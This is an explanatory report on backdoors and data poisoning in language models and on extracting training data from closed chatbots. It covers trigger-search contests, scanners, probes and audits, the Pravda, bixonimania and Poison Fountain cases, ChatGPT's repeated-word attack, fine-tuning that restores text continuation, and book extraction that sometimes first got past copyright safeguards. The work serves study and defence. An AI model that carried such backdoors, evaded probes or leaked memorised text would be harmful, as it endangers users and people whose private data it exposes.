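*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find better ways of searching for hidden triggers. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Each trigger made its model comply with harmful requests. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, each with one guess per model. The guesses included "ILoveAppleJuice", which was exactly right, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark.

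The two best teams compared the five models with each other. All five started from the same base model, and training on a trigger changes how a model represents the trigger's tokens. Tokens whose representations differed most between models were therefore likely to belong to a trigger. The winning team used this method to narrow the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would seldom have such a set of models to compare. The teams also knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did and how long the trigger could be, and the organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. Even so, most entries fell well short of the real triggers. However, a defender does not need the exact trigger. One team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and had a stronger effect.

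### Reconstructing triggers from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and can therefore leak their own triggers. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what the model writes next, under 510 different sampling settings.
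2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate before ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its answers.

Leaving out some corrections, the score for a candidate *x* is the average over the prompts of

*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, attention being the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest, so *A* is low. *H* is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which collapses when a trigger forces a fixed response. *D* is the average log-probability of the answer the model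 gave without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

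A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

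The researchers planted the backdoors in their own test models by fine-tuning. They did not test whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through pretraining, which it may have memorised less well. The scanner also looks for fixed strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites some backdoors triggered by pieces spread across a conversation and others triggered by fine-tuning the model. The latter would have no string to reconstruct.

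*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by meaning, in this case an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model related to the backdoor. The test used only the scanner's first step, with simpler sampling, but it suggests that memorised text may be little help in detecting backdoors triggered by a topic or attitude.

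The scanner requires the model's weights, and Microsoft says it does not work on models available only through an API. The developer of a closed model can scan it, but customers have to trust the developer's result.

### Monitoring internal activity

A developer can also watch for a backdoor while people are using the model, with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Matsuoka cites experiments in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one triggered and one normal case, a probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though the researchers had trained them on general pairs of contrasting texts, with no information about the trigger.

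A probe can flag a backdoor only when the trigger appears in the input. It could therefore protect users after release, but it cannot show beforehand whether a model is backdoored unless the developer's tests happen to include the trigger. Matsuoka also warns that the signal may differ in other model families, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known probe. Such evasion would be hard for an outsider who supplies only data and does not control training.

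Developers may be able to detect a trigger without knowing how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but these patterns did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other patterns prevented the switch.

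### Auditing the finished model

In an audit, a person or another model questions the finished model to look for signs of tampering. Draganov and colleagues audited Gemma-3 student models trained to favour Reagan. The poisoned students scored about the same as a clean one on Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation. Direct questions, such as asking for the model's favourite thing, worked better. A judge flagged the poisoned students in 100% of these tests, but also flagged the clean model in 30%. A third method, which starts an answer such as "My loyalty is to" and lets the model finish it, gave mixed results.

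Direct questions and unfinished answers worked much less well on a backdoored version of Phantom Transfer. The researchers had Gemma rewrite prompts to covertly favour Reagan and answer them in a way that covertly favoured Catholicism, then mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The student models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and to a lesser extent when it mentioned the United States. An auditor who never raised either subject would probably miss the bias.

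An auditor can do more with access to the training data and the original model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after training on it. The agent could read examples, question both models and run safety tests, to which it could add any suspicious string it had found in the data. The researchers tested it on eight attacks, including a backdoor and subliminal learning, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. Every poisoned dataset had passed ordinary content moderation.

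With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. When Egler and colleagues raised the threshold to eliminate that false alarm, detection fell to 6.2%, although a version with fewer tools still detected 45.3%. The 56.2% figure is therefore quite uncertain.

Reading the data was among the agent's most useful abilities, because it could spot a possible trigger and then try it on the model. This is practical for a fine-tuning dataset with thousands of examples, but no agent could read trillions of tokens of web text so closely. An auditor looking for a backdoor planted in pretraining would therefore have far fewer clues about what to test.

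## Has anyone poisoned a production model outside the laboratory?

Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, but Tay learned from its conversations as they happened. Poisoning is much harder to prove in a current chatbot, because its developer trains it in advance on private data. The best-known possible cases involve a Russian propaganda network, an invented eye disease, and tools that artists and website owners use against AI companies. Chatbots have repeated some of the false claims, but there is no proof in any of these cases that the material changed a released model through training.

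### What would prove a case

A chatbot can give a false answer for many reasons. To show that planted text caused it through training, an investigator would need the following evidence:

- The text was online before the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data.
- The effect appears with web search switched off. Otherwise, the chatbot may be repeating a page it has just retrieved.
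- A comparison rules out an ordinary mistake. The investigator could put the same question to a model with an earlier cutoff, or ask about an equally obscure falsehood that nobody has published. If the chatbot accepts the unpublished falsehood just as often, it is probably just agreeing with the question.
- Ideally, the developer confirms that the text was in the training data. With a closed model, only the developer can check this directly or retrain without the text to see whether the effect disappears.

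### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of websites that translates and republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and argued that its real audience was chatbots rather than people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

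Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan's network of fake local news sites, covered in an earlier audit (Sadeghi, 2024), was separate from Pravda, so his remark is weak evidence of what Pravda's operators intend.

Pravda's claims have also spread beyond its own websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network in Wikipedia's sources, in user-written notes on X and in chatbot answers. A developer could therefore collect some of these claims without crawling a Pravda site.

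Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's conclusion. They argue that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They suggest that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", topics with so little reputable coverage that poor sources dominate search results.

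In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The researchers ran each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, giving

4 chatbots × 2 locations × 4 runs × 13 prompts = 416 answers.

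Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to the prompts based on obscure stories, and none to the prompts about widely debunked claims. This supports the idea that chatbots cite Pravda when they find few other sources.

However, only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support, so data voids do not explain most of them. The other 17 must have had another source, such as a different website, training data, or a guess. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. A model that had learned a claim in training could also repeat it without a link, so a small number of links is weak evidence of whether poisoning worked.

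Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots invented the false claims, because several of them supported the same ones. But the chatbots had received the same prompts, and a leading question can cause different models to make similar mistakes. The study covered 416 answers from four chatbots, and the researchers describe it as preliminary.

The two sides also use the term "LLM grooming" differently. Alyukov and colleagues define it as a form of data poisoning. NewsGuard's report describes Pravda as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, and Sadeghi later defined grooming as getting content into what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". Under Sadeghi's definition, the network succeeds when a chatbot quotes a Pravda page from a web search, even if the chatbot's model never trained on that page.

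A data void does not rule out deliberate manipulation either. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian state media in chatbot answers, notes that hostile states may target such gaps on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Even so, anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps by accident.

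Neither audit separated what the models had learned in training from what they looked up. Alyukov and colleagues tested the ordinary web versions of chatbots, which were connected to search engines, to see what typical users would see. Retrieval is the best explanation for the links to Pravda. Some of NewsGuard's test stories dated back to 2022, so the models may also have trained on them, but these results cannot show whether they did. Any effect of such training may have been small, since fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted comments in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

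A later informal check gave different results again. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the writer tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls the test anecdotal, and better search results could explain the difference even if the models had not changed.

### Bixonimania, an invented disease

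In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers without peer review) about it. The hoax was easy to spot because the lead author's name meant "lying loser" and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

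Osmanovic Thunström wanted to trace text from the web through training and into a chatbot's answers. The word served the same purpose as the canaries that Carlini's team planted in a model's training data, except that she had no access to the data.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a "relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. The chatbots also suggested bixonimania in response to some questions that asked about discoloured eyelids without using the word. A chatbot is very unlikely to produce the same invented word by chance, so the planted text must have reached it somehow.

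The chatbots' 2024 answers are much more likely to have come from retrieval than from training. They appeared within about four months of the first posts, and a developer usually needs longer than that to collect data and then train, test and release a model. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's Bing search engine. When *Nature* exposed the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to correct their answers, which can happen as soon as new articles appear in search results.

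Training is a more plausible explanation for later answers, because developers had time to train new models on the preprints by 2026. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT first called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" and a few days later said it was real. Random variation or different search results could explain the reversal, so it does not show what the model had learned. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, which does not explain where ChatGPT got the word.

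The OECD also lists the case in a database of AI incidents, under *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), because chatbots gave people false medical information. The listing does not establish whether that information came from training or search.

Repeating the experiment with the same word would now be difficult. Some scientists have cited the fake preprints, and bixonimania has a Wikipedia page, so a future model could learn the word from those papers or from Wikipedia without having trained on the original hoax. A new experiment would need a new word, kept out of the news until researchers had tested several generations of models with web search turned off.

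### Nightshade

Some artists poison their own work to discourage AI companies from using it. Nightshade, a program from an academic research group, makes changes to an image that people can hardly see but that mislead a model trained on it. For example, a model might learn features of a cat from pictures labelled as dogs.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to generative AI, reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024. It also cites a finding by Nightshade's developers that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt the pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a chosen prompt.

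Neither figure shows an effect on a company's released model. The number of downloads does not measure how many altered images people posted or how many a developer collected. The Stable Diffusion XL result comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the training. According to Zhang and colleagues, later research found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images. Routine image processing could therefore weaken the poison even if the developer did not know about it.

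### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and false text for AI crawlers to collect. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and it became widely known in January 2026. Website owners set up their servers to forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which generates new material for each request. Owners can also hide links to the service in their pages.

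Its organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. An anonymous source told *The Register* that members of the project work for major US AI companies, and *Futurism* repeated the claim. *Futurism* notes that nobody knows how many websites will adopt the service or how easily AI companies will filter out its output.

The project has a dedicated forum on Reddit, where one developer wrote more than half of the posts whose author is known. Claims that the service works appeared in 39.5% of the forum's threads and doubts in 16.3%. Data poisoning accounted for only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified across Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI.

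The researchers collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026. Three people checked 322 of them by hand for false facts, broken logic and misuse of programming tools. They found at least one such defect in 109 of 164 code samples (66.5%) and 110 of 158 text samples (69.6%). For example, one sports report named a baseball team that does not exist, and a program with reversed logic tried to save a list only when the list was missing.

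The researchers then ran the material through publicly available filters that developers use to clean training data.

| Material | Filter | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code | StarCoder2 | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | StarCoder2 | 95.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | C4 | 50.8% |
| Poison Fountain text | FineWeb | 13.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | DCLM-baseline | 0.1% |

The filters check a document's form, not its accuracy. They rejected most of the poisoned text because it looked like technical documentation, and FineWeb and DCLM-baseline rejected nearly all genuine documentation too. The code results are weak evidence about web crawling, because StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories. The 93.6% figure would matter only if someone first uploaded the code there, a step that a separate tool already automates.

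Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain that Common Crawl had collected between January and June 2026. All 14 came from the developer's own web address. The researchers also checked one website that someone else had connected to the service, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Commercial AI crawlers may have collected more, but the companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or store.

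These 14 documents are very unlikely to damage a large model. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project draws on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough. But the 250 documents in that research all taught one response to one trigger. Poison Fountain's documents contain many different errors with no common trigger and are meant to make a model worse in general, so their share of the training data matters more than their number. Two of the monthly crawls in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, contain more than 443 million documents.

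Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so its effect on a model is unknown. The service generates new text for every request, so investigators cannot search a dataset for known passages, and a model trained on the material would have no particular phrase to reproduce.

### A planted page in a training dataset

The clearest evidence that output from an anti-AI tool has reached a training dataset comes from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. It strings together words that often follow one another in real writing, so the sentences look normal but make little sense. Nepenthes is meant mainly to waste crawlers' time and bandwidth, not to change what models learn. Iocaine works similarly, and Alden (2026) explains in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that it aims to make collecting web text too expensive to be worthwhile.

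Zhang and colleagues searched two crawls in FineWeb and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second, so both came from the same crawler visit. Common Crawl had stored 36 maze pages in those two crawls. The researchers' own version of the FineWeb filters kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so they would have expected about one of the 36 to appear in FineWeb.

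This confirms that text from such a tool can pass through a real crawler and filters into a published dataset. But a single page of nonsense is very unlikely to measurably affect a model, and the researchers did not test any models trained on FineWeb.

### Why the lack of proof is weak evidence

If successful poisoning would probably go unnoticed, the lack of a proven case says little about whether it has happened. Let *p* be the probability someone initially gives to a successful attack having taken place, and *d* the probability that such an attack would have come to light by now. If none has come to light, the probability should fall to

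*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

For example, someone who starts at 50% and thinks an attack would have a 10% chance of discovery should lower their estimate only to about 47%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

A backdoor would probably go undiscovered, because it stays inactive without its trigger and outsiders can't inspect the training data or weights. Even when it activates, the user may mistake the result for an ordinary error. A developer that finds poison before release can remove it without telling anyone.

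Poison that affects ordinary answers should be easier to notice. If Poison Fountain had badly damaged a popular coding model, many programmers would have seen the results. But they would have struggled to tell poison from other causes of bad code. The developer might also have noticed the drop in quality during testing and never released the model.

Developers could answer some of these questions with records they already have. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that Common Crawl contained output from three sources, all of which they had found through public Reddit posts. A company could search its own crawl records for those sources' web addresses, although this would miss any attacker who had not advertised the attack.

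## Can queries recover a closed model's training data?

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, but they can sometimes get the model to reproduce parts of it. Researchers have recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT and nearly complete novels from one version of Claude, when both models were commercially available. But most attempts to recover a particular book returned 10% of it or less.

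### Why models memorise text

A model learns to predict text mostly by picking up general patterns of language, but it can also memorise the exact wording of a passage. According to *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), earlier research found that memorisation depends strongly on how often the text appears in the training data, how large the model is, and how much context the prompt supplies.

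Repetition probably matters because every copy of a passage pushes the weights towards the same words. A larger model has more parameters in which to store exact wording. Longer context helps with retrieval because 50 words from a novel usually have only one continuation, while thousands of different sentences begin "It was a". Poisoning can also make a model leak more training data, but researchers have recovered a great deal without it.

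In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how the size of open models affects the amount of training data that can be extracted from them. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted the distinct 50-token passages that came from training data. For the GPT-Neo family, the count rose from 365,479 at 1.3 billion parameters to 591,475 at 6 billion. For Pythia, it rose from 811,384 at 1.4 billion to 1,281,172 at 6.9 billion. Both families trained on the same dataset, The Pile, so something other than size or data must explain the large gap between them.

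These counts also depend on how long the researchers keep querying. The largest GPT-Neo model at first produced fewer different passages than the smallest Pythia model, but the Pythia model later began to repeat itself more. With 500 times as much output, the GPT-Neo model produced more than 30 million different passages. A short test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

### How researchers measure extraction

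The usual test requires a copy of the training data. Researchers take 100 tokens from it, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) writes the training sequence *z* as a prefix followed by a target:

*z* = *z*₁…*z*₅₀ ‖ *z*₅₁…*z*₁₀₀

Text that passes this test is "discoverably" memorised. By this measure, many language models have memorised about 1% of their training data.

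A real attacker has to find prompts that work without access to the training data. Text that can be recovered this way is "extractably" memorised. The early attack on GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 such passages, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues found that the attack had probably worked much better, but the original researchers couldn't confirm most of its successes because they had checked GPT-2's outputs by searching Google by hand. When Nasr's team used the same kind of prompts on open models and searched the training data by computer, they found hundreds of thousands or millions of memorised passages per model.

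The length of the match matters because probabilities multiply. If a model gives each correct token a probability *p*, it produces a run of *n* correct tokens with probability *pⁿ*. Even if the model could guess every token of an unfamiliar text half the time, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵.

For a memorised text with *p* = 0.98, the chance would be about 36%. But the chance of getting 500 tokens right would be about 1 in 24,000, so attackers recover long texts in short pieces.

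Nasr and colleagues also had an empirical reason for choosing 50 tokens, about 38 words. They compared a large training dataset with news articles written after it was created and found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe.

Even a long match between a model's output and its training data may not show memorisation. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it memorised that sentence in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that less obvious versions of this problem arise in realistic tests. It proposes comparing the probability a model gives to a training passage with the probabilities it gives to similar text from outside the training data. The passage counts as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher.

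### Checking matches when the training data is secret

For closed models, Nasr and colleagues built a substitute for the missing training data. They merged four large public training datasets, mostly web text, into a nine-terabyte collection. They then searched it for every 50-token passage in a model's output.

To make this fast, they used a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a passage by repeatedly halving the range it has to search.

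A match is strong evidence that the model trained on a copy of the passage, because the same 50 tokens would hardly ever appear by chance. It does not prove that OpenAI got that copy from any of these four datasets. The method also misses a lot, because it cannot confirm text that is absent from the collection, such as licensed or private documents, and it ignores passages that differ by a single token.

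### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

In 2023, ChatGPT appeared to reveal very little of its training data under the standard test. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, with short random snippets from Wikipedia and generated 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of the output matched text in their collection.

The researchers then asked the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was word-for-word training data. The model produced training data at about 150 times the rate it had with the earlier prompts. For about $200, the researchers recovered several megabytes of text, including more than 10,000 different training passages, and they estimated that they could recover at least ten times as much with a larger budget.

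*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longest extracted passage was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters. The researchers checked 15,309 outputs with an automated tool, and 9.5% contained what looked like phone numbers or email addresses. The attack produced training data over 164 times as often with the word "company" as with "know". Nobody has fully explained why the attack worked.

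ChatGPT might have done well on the standard test because it had memorised very little, or because post-training had hidden what it had memorised. A sister model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation produced about 40 times as much training data from the same Wikipedia snippets, which pointed to the second explanation. Post-training had taught ChatGPT to answer messages rather than continue them, and the chat service also wrapped each message in a conversation format. A test that relies on the model continuing a text therefore recovered almost nothing, although the memorised text was still in the weights.

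Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI has since blocked it. The team says the underlying problem remains, because the model still contains the text and other prompts might make it diverge. The attack did not work on GPT-4. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts but reproduced text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113.

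### Fine-tuning a model to continue text

The 2025 paper adds a more general attack. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to turn chat models back into models that continue whatever text they receive. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 passages, gave it 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and measured how much of the output matched their collection, excluding matches with the fine-tuning data.

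| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on public documents | After fine-tuning on passages extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA2-Chat (70 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. LLaMA2-Chat is open, so the researchers could compare it with the version before chat training, which scored 4.11%. Fine-tuning restored only part of what that earlier version would reproduce, and the same may be true of the closed models.

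This attack can also target a chosen document. When the researchers gave fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the beginning of a book excerpt, it produced the next 50 tokens exactly about 4% of the time. The figure was over 75% for passages they already knew it had memorised. The 4% may understate the risk to texts in the training data, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many of the excerpts were in that data. Fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of several *New York Times* articles.

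Nasr and colleagues expect this attack to be harder to block than the repeated-word attack, because a developer would have to significantly change its fine-tuning service.

### Extracting whole books

The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short and random. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright.

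The researchers gave a model the first few words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as the original does. If the reply roughly matched the book's next words, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the text. They stopped when the model returned a refusal or a message that the book had ended, or when they reached a limit on the number of requests. In some cases, they first had to get past safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text.

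To measure success, they calculated "near-verbatim recall", the share of a book's words that appeared in long, nearly exact passages in the right order:

1. A program finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
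4. It adds up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divides by the length of the book.

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, for example, small formatting differences split the match into six pieces. Together, the pieces contained 141 matching words, so they counted. A scene that followed the plot of *A Game of Thrones* in different words did not count.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher recall than its detailed results, without explaining the difference.

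| Model | Recall in abstract | Recall in detailed results | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 92.3% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 74.0% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 69.0% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But only 11 of the 45 runs in the detailed results recovered more than 10% of a book, and eight of those were with Claude. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words.

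Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings for each model separately. GPT-4.1's low score is a particularly poor measure of what it had memorised, because it usually refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter. In an informal trial, they also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they could not reliably do through the API.

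Claude was expensive to query because long conversations cost more to continue. The *Harry Potter* run took 480 requests, in which the model processed about 29 million input tokens and wrote about 118,000 output tokens. At $120, this is an impractical way to read a novel, but the cost is less of an obstacle to someone who wants evidence that a company trained on it.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though the researchers do not say their report was the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

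### How long does a match have to be?

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and generated 100 versions of each excerpt. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, even when the fine-tuning data came from a different author. Such figures can change greatly with the choice of measure.

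Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this headline figure is invalid. Cooper also worked on the book study by Ahmed and colleagues and on both papers by Nasr and colleagues. There are two main objections:

- The measure counts a match of only five words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in almost any novel. A book divided into 300 excerpts also produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times the length of the book, so there are many chances for a short phrase to match.
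- The summaries may give away the wording. They were about half as long as the excerpts and followed the same order. Liu and colleagues removed matches that repeated five or more words of the summary, but a summary that mentions two cups in a kitchen still makes "two cups on the table" easier to guess.

Liu and colleagues report some checks. Given the same kind of summaries before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered only about 7% of a book on average, with no exact passage longer than 26 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories added little. Leaked wording is therefore unlikely to explain everything. But a model that has learned to write like a novelist may also guess more of a novelist's phrases. A better check would be to give the fine-tuned models summaries of a book published after their training, which they could not have memorised.

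The study's longer matches are much stronger evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. When the fine-tuning data came from another author, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in passages of more than 50 words. That is roughly

0.485 × 0.056 ≈ 2.7%

of the text. A few books were far above this average. Passages of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. The study therefore shows extensive memorisation of some books, but not that the models memorised most of nearly every book they covered at a high rate.

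### Are famous books a fair test?

Both studies used books that a model was especially likely to have memorised. Ahmed and colleagues picked most of theirs because earlier research had found them heavily memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The web contains many copies of such books and many quotations from them. The method failed on all four models for only one title, *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much of an ordinary book, let alone a private letter, an attacker could recover.

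The random passages from ChatGPT are less open to this objection, because Nasr and colleagues did not choose them in advance. The passages included both contact details and well-known text. But the method could confirm only passages that also appeared in public datasets, and many of those passages, like terms of service, probably occur on many web pages. Neither kind of experiment measures the risk to a document that appeared only once in the training data and nowhere in public.

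Another objection is that a model could have learned a passage from quotations on websites without training on the book, which is quite likely for famous lines. To test this for longer passages, Liu and colleagues searched two web datasets totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the extracted passages were missing from both, as were about 90% of those longer than 150 words. By contrast, 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books.

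This supports the view that the models trained on full copies, but it does not show where the copies came from. The two datasets do not include the whole web, and a search for exact matches misses quotations with slightly different punctuation. Ahmed and colleagues claim that a model trained on the passages they extracted. They claim that it trained on a whole book only for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely.

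A novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, served as a check for coincidence. None of the models could continue its opening.

Objections about the source of a passage matter most in piracy disputes. They matter little to a person whose phone number a chatbot reveals, because the number has been exposed, whatever its source.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a certain text was in the training data, so the model does not have to reproduce the text. The simplest method is to measure perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than comparable new text, so unusually low perplexity suggests membership.

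Low perplexity is weaker evidence than extraction that a model trained on a text, because text can be easy to predict for other reasons. A standard legal notice, for example, has low perplexity even if the model never trained on that particular copy. To judge whether a text's perplexity is unusually low, the attacker needs similar texts that the model certainly did not train on, and these are hard to find when the training data is secret. If the comparison texts differ in subject or date from the texts being tested, the attacker can mistake the effect of that difference for evidence of training.

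A model can also train on a text without showing any sign of it. Nasr and colleagues point out that if other training examples contain the same information, one more example may hardly change the model's behaviour. A negative result therefore does not prove that the text was not in the training data.

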